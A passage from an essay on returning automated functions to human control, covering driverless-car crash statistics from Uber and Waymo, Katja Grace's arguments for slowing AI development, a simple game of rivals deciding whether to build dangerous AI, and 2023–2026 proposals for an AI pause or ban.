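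Norman's position changed with events. In *Automatic Cars Or Distracted Drivers* (2015), Norman dropped an earlier call to go slowly, because phones and screens were making drivers worse while automation was improving. Then in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away. Days later, in *The driverless car revolution must proceed with caution* (San Diego Union-Tribune, 2018), Norman said carmakers "need to slow down" and proposed safety certification modelled on drug trials. The article was wrong to call one death in about four million driverless miles an impressively low rate. By its own national totals, human drivers would have caused about 0.05 deaths over that distance.

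The record is now much longer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had on similar streets. They had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked Waymo's record using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The difference ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, according to Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), perhaps partly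 because cities differ in which crashes are reported to the police.

Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe", since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Their results apply only to Waymo, because other companies do not publish enough data on how far their cars drive. They also note that single crashes were enough to end the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise, which supports Kalra's worry about a backlash.

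These results support one part of the cliff-edge principle and undermine another. Waymo's cars do all the driving within their service areas, with some remote assistance, and have done well without a standby driver. But they are not perfect, and Young and Stanton wanted people to keep control until automation had "perfect reliability". If cities had insisted on that, people would have driven those 271 million miles and, on Waymo's figures, had about 840 more injury crashes. The industry also did not skip the intermediate stage entirely, since companies first tested their cars with safety drivers.

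### The case for slowing AI

Returning a function to human control cannot undo some harms. Suppose the system in the two-year example also has a 1% chance of causing a one-off loss of 1,000 in its first year, and that trials would reveal this danger. Deploying first then yields −0.2$c$, so waiting is better even if reversal causes no loss ($c = 0$). People who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction have in mind a far larger loss of this kind.

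In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people with this fear dismissed the option of slowing AI too quickly. Slowing could mean cutting funding, moving researchers to safer projects, or halting some kinds of work until strong evidence shows they are safe. Grace tentatively favours doing something like this, but mainly argues that it deserves serious thought.

Grace argues that societies often hold back valuable technologies, despite the common objection that nobody can, and lists human cloning, nuclear energy and much medical research as examples. Restraint in medical research can also do harm. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

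Critics also say that slowing AI would gain only a couple of years. Grace thinks even that would be valuable, because safety research would continue and politics and public opinion can change quickly. Grace answers the complaint that regulators do not understand AI by saying that slowing a field takes less understanding than steering it. That is probably true, but clumsy rules could also slow safety research and useful applications.

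Grace has no decisive answer to the arguments that fast progress now might be safer. Steady progress could prevent any one developer from suddenly pulling ahead. Safety research may also be most productive shortly before dangerous systems exist, in which case it would be better to delay later. Grace considers these arguments plausible but unproven. They also give people who want a delay a reason to say when it should happen and how they would use the time.

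### Reverting alone

A firm or state that acts alone in returning a function to human control may lose out to rivals that keep it automated. Its costs rise, including pay for staff its rivals no longer employ. The risk may not fall either, because the automated work can move elsewhere, as trading did in the 2010 flash crash when only one exchange slowed down.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a dangerous technology too early because outsiders bear part of the damage it can cause. If firms bear little enough of the damage themselves, some would keep using the technology after a disaster even where they could switch back. The model's remedies are sector-specific taxes or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Both apply to every firm in a sector, so no firm has to act alone.

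Competition does not always favour the machine, however. Grace describes a simple game in which two sides each decide whether to build a dangerous AI. Building costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from its rival. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both sides 10. One side's average results are:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **This side builds** | −6 | −1 |
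| **This side holds back** | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so both could hold back without a treaty if each trusted the other to do so. But this depends on the chance of disaster. With these payoffs, building is always better if that chance is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. Real rivals may disagree about that chance, and one that thinks it is 10% will build whatever the other does.

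The same reasoning applies to returning functions to human control. If a fault in trading software is likely to ruin any firm that uses it, each firm has its own reason to switch the software off. But if the fault mostly harms customers, the first firm to switch it off bears the expense of making everyone safer, so a regulator may have to order all the firms to switch it off at once.

### Proposals for a pause or a ban

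In 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. American proposals in 2026 go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw superintelligent systems, but it has not become law.

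Pausing the development of new models would not return any function to people, because existing software would still approve the same loans and write the same code. A bank could also return decisions on large loans to loan officers while laboratories kept training new models.

People can support reversion without supporting a pause or a ban. A transit authority can have its drivers take over on icy rails without having a view on superintelligence. Some people may even oppose a pause because they believe organisations can withdraw AI systems quickly and cheaply. The case for a pause is stronger for people who expect reversion to fail, either because nobody will be able to do the work or because the first serious mistake could be irreparable.
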